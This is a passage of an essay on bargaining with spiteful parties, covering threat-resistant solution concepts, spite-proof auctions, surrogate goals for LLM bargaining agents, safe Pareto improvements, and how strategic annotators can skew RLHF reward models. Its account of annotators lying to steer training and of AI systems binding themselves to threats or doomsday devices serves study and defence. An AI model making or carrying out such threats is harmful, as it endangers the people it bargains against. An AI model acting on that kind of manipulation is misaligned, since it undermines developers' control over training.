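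3. Add the original button, which gives Alice −60 and Bob 6. He could already produce that result by taking the settlement and destroying 54 of Alice's units, so the button is a duplicate and changes nothing.
4. Take away the settlement and the power to destroy. Losing options can't help Bob, so he gets at most 6. He can still secure 6 by pressing the button, so he gets exactly 6, and Alice gets −6.

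This leaves only the original game. The argument works for any list of options, because Bob can never do better alone than he does in the settlement. Any option worse for Alice is therefore equivalent to taking the settlement and then destroying something.

### When both parties can act

If Alice can act too, the ROSE value depends on who moves first, and a coin toss decides that. (ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction".)

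Suppose Alice moves first and commits herself to a move. Left alone, Bob would respond with whatever was best for him. She can instead pay him just enough to respond in the way that is best for the total, and keep

(the best total, given her move) − (the best Bob could do for himself, given her move)

Call the most she can keep in this way *L*<sub>A</sub>. Bob then makes a counter-offer. He guarantees her *L*<sub>A</sub> if she joins him in the plan with the highest total of all, *M*, and he keeps *M* − *L*<sub>A</sub>. If Bob moves first, he gets *L*<sub>B</sub> and Alice gets *M* − *L*<sub>B</sub>. The average of the two cases gives Alice

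*M*/2 + (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)/2

and gives Bob the rest of *M*. The first mover may also choose at random, in which case the other sees the probabilities but not the result.

The CoCo value has the same form, except that each party tries to get ahead of the other instead of keeping as much as possible after paying the other to cooperate. The difference can be large even where nobody makes threats. In the hot-dog example, the joint maximum was $240. If the first seller moves first, he does best by taking the beach. The second could earn $100 by following him there, so he pays her that much to go to the airport instead, which makes the total $180 and leaves him $80. If she moves first, she takes the beach. He could earn $50 by following her, so she pays him that much to stay away, which makes the total $240 and leaves her $190. The ROSE value is therefore $65 for him and $175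 for her, whereas the CoCo value was $95 and $145, so removing the reward for threats can leave the weaker party worse off.

By the threat-resistance result, everybody's ROSE value stays exactly the same when the parties are given buttons that destroy other parties' utility. They can press these buttons alongside any move, without losing any utility of their own. The buttons can have any finite strength, and as Diffractor points out, one party can have a powerful button while another has a weak one or none.

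Under the formula, if Bob moves first, he can keep the difference between the highest total and the most Alice could get for herself. Pressing a button that reduces Alice's payoff by 60 units lowers both amounts by 60, so what he can keep doesn't change. If he moves second, pressing the button earns him nothing, so Alice has no need to pay him more.

### What real and feigned spite still earn

If Bob gains something from pressing the button, he gets paid. The joint maximum is 0 because the best plan is to leave the button alone. Pressing it would put Bob 60 + *g* ahead of Alice. The CoCo value therefore pays him half of that lead, (60 + *g*)/2, while the ROSE value pays him *g*.

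| What pressing is worth to Bob (*g*) | CoCo value pays him | ROSE value pays him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6 | 33 | 6 |
| 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 59 | 59.5 | 59 |

The ROSE value gives Bob nothing for the power to destroy if he wouldn't enjoy using it, but it still rewards real spite in proportion to its strength. If the button costs nothing to press and Bob has a spite weight of 0.1, Alice's loss of 60 is worth 6 to him, and she pays him 6. (Strictly, about 5.5 would be enough because he also enjoys seeing her pay, but the formula assumes that a payment moves utility one for one.) If Bob upgrades to a button that would make Alice lose 600, her payment rises from 6 to 60.

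This is still much better for Alice than the best-response baseline. Suppose Bob has a spite weight of 0.2 and can burn her barn at a cost of 10 units to himself. The fire is then worth 2 to him. The ROSE value of two unrelated games is the sum of their values, so if each would otherwise get 50 of the 100 units, Bob ends up with 52. Counting only his pleasure in the fire, the best-response baseline would give him 81. (The earlier figure of 89 also counted his dislike of Alice's share.)

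One argument for giving Bob *g* is that he shouldn't have to give up something that makes him 10 units better off without getting anything in return. This is persuasive if he wants to play the trumpet, like Braithwaite's Matthew, but much less so if the 10 units are his enjoyment of Alice's loss. Anyone who draws this distinction would have to combine the ROSE value with an exclusion rule.

The payment also depends on somebody knowing *g*. A Bob who doesn't care about the button can claim that pressing it is worth 59 to him and collect 59. If he claimed 61, the joint maximum would include pressing the button, and he would get only a pleasure he doesn't feel. But if he knows roughly how much Alice stands to lose, he can collect nearly that much. Compared with the CoCo value, the ROSE value thus pays him less for having the button but more for convincingly faking malice. Claiming 59 would gain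 him only 29.5 units under the CoCo value, which already pays him 30 for the button alone.

### Threats that depend on the other party's choice

The buttons in the threat-resistance result do their damage whatever the victim does, but most real threats are conditional, including Bob's original threat to burn the barn *if talks fail*. Diffractor accepts that conditional threats can still benefit whoever makes them under the ROSE value.

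To see how much, let Alice own the field and Bob the bees. She now earns 50 from wheat, or 30 from clover, which also earns him 40. Without threats, the ROSE value gives her 50 and him 20. Suppose Bob can burn wheat but not clover, at no cost. If he moves first, he can commit to burning any wheat she plants. Her best alternative is then the 30 she earns from clover, so he keeps 40. If she moves first, they still get 50 and 20, because he has no reason to burn wheat once she has planted it. Averaging the two cases gives Alice 40 and Bob 30.

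The threat gains Bob 10 units. It would gain him no more if the fire also destroyed her house, because 40 is the most he can earn in any outcome without being paid, and the ROSE value never gives anyone more than that. Under the CoCo value, destroying the house too would gain him up to 5 units more. The gain would stop there because she would then do better to plant clover. If he could do the extra damage whatever she planted, the CoCo value would give him half a unit for every unit of extra damage, without limit.

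This limit is less secure than it looks, because it depends on what counts as an outcome without payment. Suppose that in the button example with *g* = 6, Alice can also disable the button by handing Bob 60 units. The option seems useless to her, since she loses as much by using it as she would from the worst he can do. But if Bob moves first and presses the button, the best total is now 0, because she could hand over the 60 units, while the best she can do for herself is still −60. He can therefore keep 60 instead of 6. If she moves first, he still gets 6. His average is 33, the same as his CoCo value.

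The barn example works the same way. The ROSE solution starts with the most each party could demand before the other would prefer no deal, then reduces both demands by the same amount. If only the 100 units can change hands, each can demand at most 100, so they get 50 each even if Bob will burn the barn when talks fail. But if he can also demand Alice's other property, she would give up as much as 60 units of it to save the barn, so his highest demand rises to 160. Hers is 110, because he would give up as much as 10 to avoid carrying out his threat. Each demand is reduced by 85, which leaves Alice with 25 and Bob with 75, as in Nash's theory of threats. A limit on what Bob may demand protects Alice, but somebody has to set that limit before the formula is useful.

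### The honest baker

A reader of the proposal objected that it would ruin an honest baker. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that Alice values at $5. He can give it to her or throw it away, and he doesn't care which. The most he can get without payment is $0, so under the ROSE value she pays him a cent.

He would do slightly better by calling her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she has to pay him $1.01, or he won't bake. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she could promise $1.01 either way, or $2.02 if she takes the loaf. This covers his costs but leaves him almost no profit, however much she likes his bread.

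It is hard to fix this without also paying Bob for his button. The baker has two options that are equally good for him, one of which is better for Alice by $5. If Bob gets no pleasure from his button, he also has two equally good options, one of which is better for Alice by 60 units. Apart from the amounts, the cases differ only in whether we set Alice's payoff to zero at the worse outcome or the better one. The ROSE value, like the CoCo value, ignores constants added to a party's payoffs, so neither can distinguish withholding a favour from doing harm. The CoCo value pays each man half of what is at stake for Alice, and the ROSE value pays neither.

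If Alice and the baker have to agree on the loaf's price, the ROSE solution gives the baker $2.50, as most bargaining rules would. But if Alice can also pay the button's owner not to press it, he gets his half as well. A rule that pays only the baker requires a judgment about what Alice was entitled to before Bob came along. Gauthier's proviso was an attempt to provide that kind of judgment.

### More parties, no money and later work

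An obvious way to extend the two-party formula to three or more parties is to divide them into two teams in every possible way, apply the formula to the teams, and give each person the average amount by which joining a team raises its value. Diffractor found that this can leave somebody with less than they could secure alone. Suppose one tenant in a shared house would lose 1 unit by preventing an explosion, and wouldn't mind the explosion himself. He can secure 0 by doing nothing. But whichever team he joins takes on his loss, while the other team benefits without losing anything, so his average contribution is close to −1. If the others give him that amount, he is better off letting the house explode. The final version of the ROSE value instead puts all the parties in a random order and has each one bargain with those who come later. Nobody then gets less than they could secure alone, and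 the threat-resistance result still holds.

Without money, one has to invent exchange rates between people's utilities, apply the formula as if those rates were prices, and look for rates that yield achievable payoffs. Diffractor proved that such rates exist for a broad class of rules, but the proof doesn't cover the ROSE value. The proof requires that a person whose utility has zero weight at the chosen rates still gets something for benefiting others. Under the ROSE value, the others give him only what is needed to secure his help, and that amount shrinks to zero along with his weight.

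A bargaining problem can also have several solutions, some better for Alice and others for Bob. Diffractor suggests that they bargain over which one to choose, then over any disagreement that remains, and so on. With two parties, every solution is at least as good for each as a coin toss in which the winner picks the outcome but can't leave the loser worse off than with no deal. Each round should therefore raise the minimum both can count on and leave less to bargain over. Diffractor hasn't proved that the process works, and it's unclear whether the coin-toss guarantee holds for more than two parties. A stubborn party could also threaten to wreck everything over the last small disagreement.

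Later work may have solved the problem of conditional threats. In a comment, Diffractor reports finding a rule that seemed to avoid the problem but didn't, and then another that "provably evades" it. The comment includes neither the second rule nor its proof, and Diffractor says a lot of work remains, so the claim is promising but can't yet be relied on.

### Auctions that give spite nothing to do

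In August 2020, three telecommunications groups bid for 5G spectrum in Israel. Cellcom had to pay 30% more than its rival Pelephone for a worse bundle, and its chief executive complained that the others "chose to hurt us". In *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) ask which auctions would prevent this.

Their bidders care about their own profit first and harm others only when it costs them nothing. In Bob's terms, *s* is above zero but too small to justify giving up a single unit. Aradhye and colleagues find this more realistic for companies than a weighted utility like Bob's, because shareholders won't usually accept a loss just to inflict a larger one on a competitor. (A company may also want to weaken a rival because they compete elsewhere, which wouldn't be spite as defined here, but the results apply to it as well.)

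Second-price auctions, which Kimbrough and Reiss used to measure spite, make it easy for spiteful bidders to hurt the winner, because a loser can raise the winner's price without paying anything.

Aradhye and colleagues look for auctions that meet three conditions. Honest bidders never lose money, nobody gains by bidding dishonestly when the others are honest, and nobody can hurt another bidder by doing so without also losing something. With a single item, the only auctions that qualify are what they call threshold mechanisms. The seller fixes an order of bidders and a price for each in advance, then offers the item to each in turn until somebody accepts.

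This works because the winner's price can't depend on what the losers bid. Suppose the item is worth 80 to Alice and 50 to Bob. Bob is offered it first, at 60, and declines, so Alice buys it for 40. He could stop her only by buying it himself at a loss of 10. That loss deters the bidders in the paper, but it wouldn't deter Bob if his spite weight were above 0.25, because Alice would lose her gain of 40. Even these auctions are therefore immune only to spite that costs the spiteful bidder nothing.

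They also have to give up two things that people usually want from an auction. One is anonymity, meaning that if two bidders swap bids, they also swap outcomes. If Bob bids 70 and Alice bids 80, Bob gets the item because he is first in line, and he still gets it if they swap bids. Making their prices equal doesn't restore anonymity, because the order still favours him.

The other condition is efficiency, which here means that no loser bid more than the winner. Bob's 70 beats Alice's 80, so the auction fails this condition too. The only way to satisfy either condition is to set every price so high that nobody buys. This "null mechanism" treats everyone alike because nobody gets anything, and it counts as efficient only because there is no winner to outbid.

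The anonymity result applies only to auctions without a random element. If the seller draws the order by lot and charges everyone the same price, all bidders have the same chance beforehand, and still no one can hurt another bidder for free. The ROSE value treats the parties equally in a similar way. A lottery doesn't restore efficiency, because the item can still go to someone who values it less than another bidder does.

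The seller's loss from this depends on the number of bidders. Aradhye and colleagues work out the best prices when each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere in a given range. If the range is 0 to 100 and there are two bidders, the seller should ask the first for 62.5 and the second for 50, which raises about 39 on average. A second-price auction with the best minimum price would raise about 42 if nobody bid spitefully. With many similar bidders, the seller can set a price near the top of the range and almost certainly find a buyer, so the loss nearly disappears. But the seller has to know the range in advance, and it is an open problem how much the seller loses with a few dissimilar bidders.

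When a seller offers several different items, bidders can again act on spite. Suppose Bob chooses first and is indifferent between two items at the prices offered to him, while Alice wants only one of them. He can take the one she wants without making himself worse off. The seller could prevent this by offering everything as a single bundle or by giving each bidder a separate set of items to choose from, but either method may give items to bidders who value them less than others do.

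Fixed prices do work for several identical items if no bidder values an additional item more than the one before. The seller offers the items one at a time, at a fixed price per item for each bidder. Bob can then leave fewer for Alice only by buying more than he wants, at a loss. If he buys fewer than he wants, he leaves more for her.

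## Refusing to reward threats, and why sincere spite is harder to deter

An auctioneer can fix the prices in advance, but when nobody has imposed a rule on Alice and Bob, Alice has to decide for herself how to answer his demands. Her simplest policy is never to pay. If a selfish Bob knows this, he leaves her barn alone, because he gains nothing by threatening it and binding himself to burn it could only lose him 10 units.

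Flat refusal causes large losses when it doesn't prevent the demand. Bob may not believe that Alice will refuse, or he may have bound himself before he heard about her policy. She then loses 60 units to avoid giving up 25. Some demands are honest mistakes. If Bob thinks he should get 55 of the 100 units, a flat refusal wastes all 100 over a difference of five.

An arbitrator might find it easier than Alice would to refuse Bob's threat. Alice alone suffers the harm from a refusal, while much of the benefit goes to the people Bob would have threatened next. An arbitrator who handles all of their cases has reason to count both the harm and the benefit.

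### Accepting some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a policy that wastes less. Suppose Bob proposes how to split $10 in an ultimatum game, and Alice thinks $5 each is fair. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. He then gets slightly less than $9 × 5/9 = $5 on average, so he does better by asking for $5, which she always accepts. If he demands $9 anyway, she still gets $1 more than half the time.

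Alice accepts a demand for $6 with a probability just under 5/6. She then averages about $3.33, whereas always refusing would give her nothing. Under this policy, she refuses more often the larger the disagreement about fairness, and whether it is small or large, the demander averages less than a fair split would give.

How often Alice can safely give in to a threat depends on what Bob would lose by carrying it out. Suppose he has bound himself to burn the barn, which would lose him 10 units, unless Alice gives him 25. He loses on average by making the demand if she gives in less than 10/35 of the time, or about 29%. If he instead demands 30 units to call off the feud, which would lose him 140, she can give in up to 82% of the time. If she has no idea what he would lose, she is only safe if she never gives in.

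A refusal also has to be final. If Bob can demand $9 and then fall back on $5 whenever Alice refuses, he averages about $7.20. But always ignoring second offers would rule out some good deals, since people sometimes come back with a better offer because they have learned something new.

### When Bob enjoys being refused

All of this assumes that Bob gets nothing out of a refusal. The following extension to a spiteful Bob does not come from a published source, but it is easy to check. Suppose a refusal is as good for him as a deal that gives him *v* dollars. If Alice accepts his demand for $9 with probability *p*, it is worth

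9 × *p* + *v* × (1 − *p*)

to him on average. For the demand not to pay, this has to be less than 5, so

*p* < (5 − *v*)/(9 − *v*)

At *v* = 3, she can accept only a third of the time. At *v* = 5, no probability works, because even if she always refuses, he does as well as he would with a fair split.

With the linear utilities used earlier, *v* is the smallest share Bob would accept, which is *s*/(1 + *s*) of the whole. The table gives the limit on Alice's probability of accepting each of several demands.

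| Bob demands | No spite (*v* = 0) | *s* = 0.43 (*v* = 3) | *s* = 0.67 (*v* = 4) | *s* = 1 (*v* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | 67% | 50% | None works |
| $7 | 71% | 50% | 33% | None works |
| $9 | 56% | 33% | 20% | None works |

If Alice doesn't notice the spite, the policy fails well before that point. Suppose *v* is 3 but she accepts the $9 demand five times in nine, as she would with a selfish Bob. He then averages about $6.30, so he has good reason to keep demanding $9. She could set her acceptance probabilities for the most spiteful person she thinks she might face. That costs her nothing with a selfish Bob who knows the policy, since he asks for $5 anyway, but she would lose more deals with people who honestly disagree about what is fair.

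The policy does remove the reward for feigning moderate spite. Under the Nash solution, Bob could raise his share from $5 to $6.50 by convincing Alice that his spite weight was 0.43. Under this policy, the same claim only makes her less likely to accept a demand above $5.

Alice faces a dilemma when Bob's spite is stronger. If *v* is 6, Bob would rather have no deal than an even split. Alice could give him slightly more than $6 and keep almost $4, but a selfish Bob could then collect the same amount by claiming that his *v* was 6 too. If she can't tell the two apart, holding out for an even split gets her $5 from selfish people and nothing from spiteful ones, while paying gets her about $4 from everyone. Holding out is better as long as fewer than one in five of the people she deals with are that spiteful, which seems likely, since *v* = 6 corresponds to a spite weight of 1.5.

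Her firmness also removes a selfish Bob's reason to become spiteful or to hire someone who is. But once he has a grudge, he no longer sees a refusal as just a loss.

The same limit applies in the barn example. At a spite weight of 0.1, Bob finds the fire only slightly unpleasant, so Alice can deter his demand for 25 units only if she gives in at most 13% of the time. Above 1/6, he wants the fire, so refusing can't make him regret the demand. Policies against extortion therefore deter people who threaten harm to get something, but not people who want the harm itself, such as the sincere fanatics in the parliament of delegates.

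Paying may then be the lesser evil. At a spite weight of 0.2, less than 2 units would persuade Bob to leave the barn alone, and Alice would save 60. She would be paying for a real sacrifice, as when she paid him to plant clover. She can also refuse to pay more than that, because if she refuses, he gets only the fire. But she has to know the least he would accept, and if he holds out for 25 anyway, she loses the barn.

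### Giving threats a harmless target

If Alice can't prevent threats, she may still be able to make them less destructive. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggests that an agent adopt an extra goal that means nothing to it at first, such as preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere. The agent gives in as often as before, but if it refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the only result is a platinum sphere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" a year later.

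In Alice's case, the surrogate goal might be to stop Bob from destroying 10 units of his own money. She would have to dread this as much as losing her barn, and he would have to believe that she did. Destroying the money would cost him as much as setting the fire, so a selfish Bob would be equally willing to threaten either. In practice, she would want the substitute to cost him slightly less so that he preferred it.

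Baumann wants the change to leave threats about as profitable as they were. If it made them less profitable, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it by targeting her barn. She therefore still loses as much to extortion as before. Baumann also admits people can't easily give themselves new goals, though he wonders whether the outrage some people feel when others burn flags or holy books works similarly.

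It may be easier to give such a goal to an AI agent that bargains for somebody. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. Two methods worked much better than instructing the model to adopt the goal. One fine-tuned the model on suitable responses. The other used three separate prompts, in which the model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and answered that threat without seeing the original. Both methods matched the intended responses about equally well, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects in other situations.

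### Improvements that need no forecast

Surrogate goals are a special case of a safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses this term for a change to the instructions people give their representatives that is certain to leave everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have bargained.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative with an army, and each representative can demand the desert or hold back. If one demands it and the other holds back, the one who demands it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, they get 1 each. If both demand it, they fight a war and get −3 each.

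The countries could instead agree to send their representatives without armies. If both representatives demand the desert, there is no war, and the countries get 1 each. But each country tells its representative to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have started a war, the countries now get 1 each, and nothing else changes. Nobody has to predict how likely the war was or decide who deserves the desert. Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion.

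*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the method to conflicts that have no harmless version. In an example based on Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, so the second would never concede voluntarily.

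Before playing, the drivers agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and to act on what the slips say. They also agree on side payments that move every payoff halfway towards 5. If only one driver writes "dare", the other swerves, and they split the 8 units so that the driver who dared gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which averages −2 each. The new game has the same structure as the original, so each driver should write what they would have done in the original. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements considerably more common and larger.

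### Whether a spiteful Bob would take the substitute

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues describe a threat as harm that the threatener would "otherwise not be interested in", but a spiteful threatener is interested in the harm itself. If a substitute leaves Alice *a* units better off than the original harm and Bob *b* units better off, it changes Bob's utility by *b* − *s* × *a*, so he prefers it only if it benefits him by more than *s* units for every unit it benefits her.

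In the desert case, avoiding the war saves each country 4 units, so the improvement works for any spite weight below 1. It is much less promising in the barn case. Bob loses as much by destroying 10 units of his own money as he would from the fire, so even slight spite makes him prefer the fire. At a spite weight of 0.1, he would accept a substitute only if it cost him less than 4 units, and above 1/6 he would reject even a free one.

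Reducing how much Bob loses from the substitute threat has a drawback if Alice doesn't know how spiteful he is. A substitute that loses him 4 units would satisfy him if he is mildly spiteful, but if he is selfish, he would also lose less from threatening her and might do it more often. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a similar difficulty, where only the threatener knows how much he would lose from each threat, for example in reputation, and Bob's spite would also be private information.

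The result also depends on whom Bob hates. If he wants to frustrate Alice's AI agent, and the agent truly dreads the burning of money, he might be satisfied with burning some. But if he hates Alice, he knows that she won't care if he burns his money but will be upset if he burns her barn, so he has reason to burn the barn, and he may burn the money too.

The example from Chicken is even more fragile. When one driver dares and the other swerves, the agreement raises the loser's payoff from 1 to 3 but leaves the winner's at 5, so a winner with any spite at all would object. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the drivers can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what is written on the slips, safe improvements exist in nearly every game that is not constant-sum. A game is constant-sum if the players' utilities always add up to the same number. Two parties who both have a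 spite weight of 1 are always in such a game, because each cares only about how far ahead they are, so nothing can make both of them better off.

### When both sides hold firm

Refusal policies can also cause the conflicts they are meant to prevent. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If both do so before either can check what the other has done, the demands are incompatible and neither can back down. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the two conflict, but the other could then exploit that promise by demanding more.

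Probabilistic acceptance softens such a clash but doesn't remove it. Suppose Alice and Bob each sincerely believe that they deserve $6 of the $10. If Bob proposes to take $6, Alice thinks his fair share is $4 and accepts just under two thirds of the time. If each believes they deserve $9 and Bob proposes to take that much, she accepts only about one time in nine. A spiteful Bob can cite an established theory to support his claim to more than half, because the Nash solution would give him $7.50 at a spite weight of 1.

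It is also hard to tell which of them is making the threat. Alice would rather have $1 than nothing, so when she announces that she will leave both of them with nothing unless Bob offers her $5, she is making a threat by the definition used so far. Bob's announcement that he won't take less than $9 has the same form, and if he commits first, he can say that he is the one refusing to give in. The difference is that $5 is judged fair and $9 isn't, so a policy of refusing threats can't replace a theory of fairness. Sophisticated agents may be able to read each other's code, but that doesn't solve the problem, because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes, it could make aggressive commitments more credible too.

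Safe Pareto improvements leave the parties' demands unchanged and make a clash between them less harmful, so the parties don't have to settle what is fair. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI system demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. They could agree in advance that if their demands clash, they will fight without the device.

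But if a clash does less harm, each side may be tempted to demand more. DiGiovanni therefore expects a party to agree only if taking part won't change what the other side demands. The parties may also disagree about which of several improvements to adopt, which is a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each party would still want to take part. These include that each can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects those who opt out to bargain harder against those who take part.

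Someone who values the destruction itself may opt out for a simpler reason. He would want to keep the doomsday device if setting it aside would spare the other side far more than it spared him.

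## Where the problem arises in negotiating what an AI should value

Governments and companies might one day negotiate an advanced AI system's objectives directly. Developers already train AI systems on feedback from many people who disagree, and AI agents may eventually bargain for their users. Spite could benefit Bob in all three settings, but his leverage would have a different source in each. It depends on which preferences count, what happens if there is no agreement, and whether anyone can check for spite.

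### Governments and companies

Governments can negotiate without a formula. Each can ask for anything, including a rival's decline, and the others decide how much to concede. If the talks fail, each government does what it can alone.

In an online exchange about the parliament of delegates, one participant argued that force limits what weak parties can ask for, because a strong party might think it would do better to kill the dissenting minority and negotiate with the rest.

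Suppose Alice's country could seize all 100 units but would lose 20 of them in the fighting. Her fallback is 80 and Bob's is 0, so the Nash solution gives them 90 and 10. If Bob has a spite weight of 1, he gets 15. His spite gains him only 5 units here, compared with 25 when neither could take anything by force, because an agreement creates only 20 units. If he could instead commit to sabotage that would lower her fallback by 30 units and leave his unchanged, he would get 25 units without any spite. So when the parties have unequal power, the ability to do harm probably matters more than spite.

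The participant also doubted that the United States, Britain, China and Russia would ever agree to the parliament of delegates. Cederborg accepted this, since the parliament's weakness is now public knowledge. But negotiators could still adopt another scheme with a flaw nobody has noticed. Cederborg considers the effect on Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. A deal could satisfy every government involved and still have the AI adopt other people's preferences about Steve, without giving him any say over which ones.

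Hostile preferences may be harder to leave out here than in the earlier examples. Another participant warned that excluding people makes agreement less likely and could lead to a war over the AI's goals, but thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter. That is plausible for scattered individuals, but less so for a government that shares their views and has an army.

Nobody can easily check a government's motives either. Inspectors may be able to find a secret AI project, but they can't establish what a government would have done without a deal, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust. The balance of power may also shift during the talks, so a party might delay, or sign an agreement it intends to break later.

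### Bargaining in a very rich world

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, discusses a more distant future in which groups with different values trade over the resources of many galaxies. Such trade could give everyone nearly everything they want. For example, if most people want a familiar kind of utopia in the Milky Way and a few want as much happiness as possible anywhere, the few can have the other galaxies.

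Threats could spoil negotiations over what an AI should value. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a group that does care hands over its resources. The group making the threat doesn't have to be spiteful; it only has to know what the other group dreads. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

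Threats that people carry out could destroy most of the future's value, even if they use only a small share of its resources. The essay considers several kinds of moral view and finds only one on which a mostly great future still looks likely in that case. On this view, there is a limit to how good the future can be, good and bad things offset each other, and bad things don't weigh much more heavily than good ones.

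The essay also suggests superintelligent AI could make contracts ironclad. This would help honest traders, but it would also let a selfish Bob commit to burning the barn. Laws against threats might help, though Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure every group would accept such laws or that they would last. They say they haven't studied threats in depth and that little public writing on them exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. They offer a theoretical argument and no experiments.

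Wealth could make spite more important. Forethought expects very rich people to spend extra resources on the wants that are slowest to satisfy, and some of these may be unkind. Somebody might want more galactic art installations than a rival has. If he cares only about the size of his lead, his spite weight is 1, meaning he values the rival losing an installation as much as gaining one himself.

The same reasoning applies to milder spite. Suppose Bob's satisfaction from his own units is their square root, and each unit that Alice holds annoys him by 0.01. When he has 100 units, one more is worth about 0.05 to him, so his spite weight is 0.2. When he has 10,000, one more is worth only about 0.005, so his spite weight is 2. His dislike of her hasn't changed, but he gains less from each extra unit of his own. In this example, Alice should want to settle before Bob becomes rich. The essay notes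 that Nash bargaining could produce very different results depending on whether it happens before or after people become rich.

### Training on many people's feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses from a language model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

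Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people disagree, the reward model is an aggregation rule. They show that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Scoring responses by how often annotators prefer them to the alternatives gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose three of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. Averaged over the two alternatives, annotators prefer A 80% of the time and B 70% of the time, so A wins. But if the two who prefer B claim that A is worse than C, A's average falls to 60% and B wins.

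| Response | Everyone is honest | Two annotators lie about A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

The two liars give the same answers whether they want B or want to deny A to the people it would help. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing in 2024 that annotators can have incentives to misreport their preferences, and suggests rules that are harder to manipulate.

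According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before training. The best response is then the one that wins the most pairwise contests. This would defeat the lie in the example, because A still beats both B and C by three votes to two. But a response that insults two annotators would also win if the other three mildly enjoyed it, however strongly the two objected.

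Bob can't gain by refusing to agree in this setting, because the developer will train the model anyway and an annotator who walks out only loses influence. He therefore has no disagreement point to move, and his spite affects the outcome only if the rule counts it.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that try to maximise the annotators' average satisfaction, which amounts to using the utilitarian sum. They prove that with one existing method, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the annotator disagrees strongly with everybody else and gets his way by exaggerating his interest in a feature that nobody, including him, cares about.

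Removing every incentive to lie can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. By a classic theorem about voting, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that with *k* annotators, any fully manipulation-proof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction.

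One proposed compromise uses medians. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the fifth annotator claims 10 instead of 3, the average rises from 1.8 to 3.2, but the median stays at 2. The method estimates each annotator's weights from the comparisons and takes the median for each feature, with some caution about estimation errors. This nearly removes the incentive to lie, provided there is enough data and the model can vary the features independently.

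In the method's model, an annotator's satisfaction depends on the situation and the AI's response, not on how satisfied the other annotators are. Spite could enter only as a preference for some harmful feature, such as insults aimed at heretics, and would count like any other preference. Taking the median would stop a small spiteful minority from getting its way by exaggerating, but a spiteful majority would still get its way. Making Bob report his preferences truthfully also doesn't protect Alice if he really wants her to lose.

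The available checks on annotators have the same limit. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who pick the better response. This should catch careless users, but a spiteful user can still recognise the better response. Developers could also pay people for honesty, although *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most such schemes cover a single round of reports. Workers who give feedback repeatedly have more chances to mislead the developer to gain influence later.

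### Nash's rule in AI research

"Nash learning from human feedback", which Halpern and colleagues also describe, is closer to voting than to Nash bargaining, despite the shared name. Two versions of a language model compete to produce the response that people prefer, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium of this contest. The method does not multiply people's gains over a disagreement point, as Nash bargaining does.

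*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the Nash bargaining solution, but the bargainers are parts of a single model and have no preferences for harming one another. *Projection Optimization* (2025) comes closer to combining people's values. It lets developers train a model for several groups using a family of rules that ranges from the sum of the groups' satisfaction to the satisfaction of the worst-off group, with the Nash product in between.

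To apply Nash's rule to people, a developer would also have to say what each person gets if there is no agreement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers usually leave this fallback implicit. It is hard to test how a fallback holds up against threats when it hasn't been stated.

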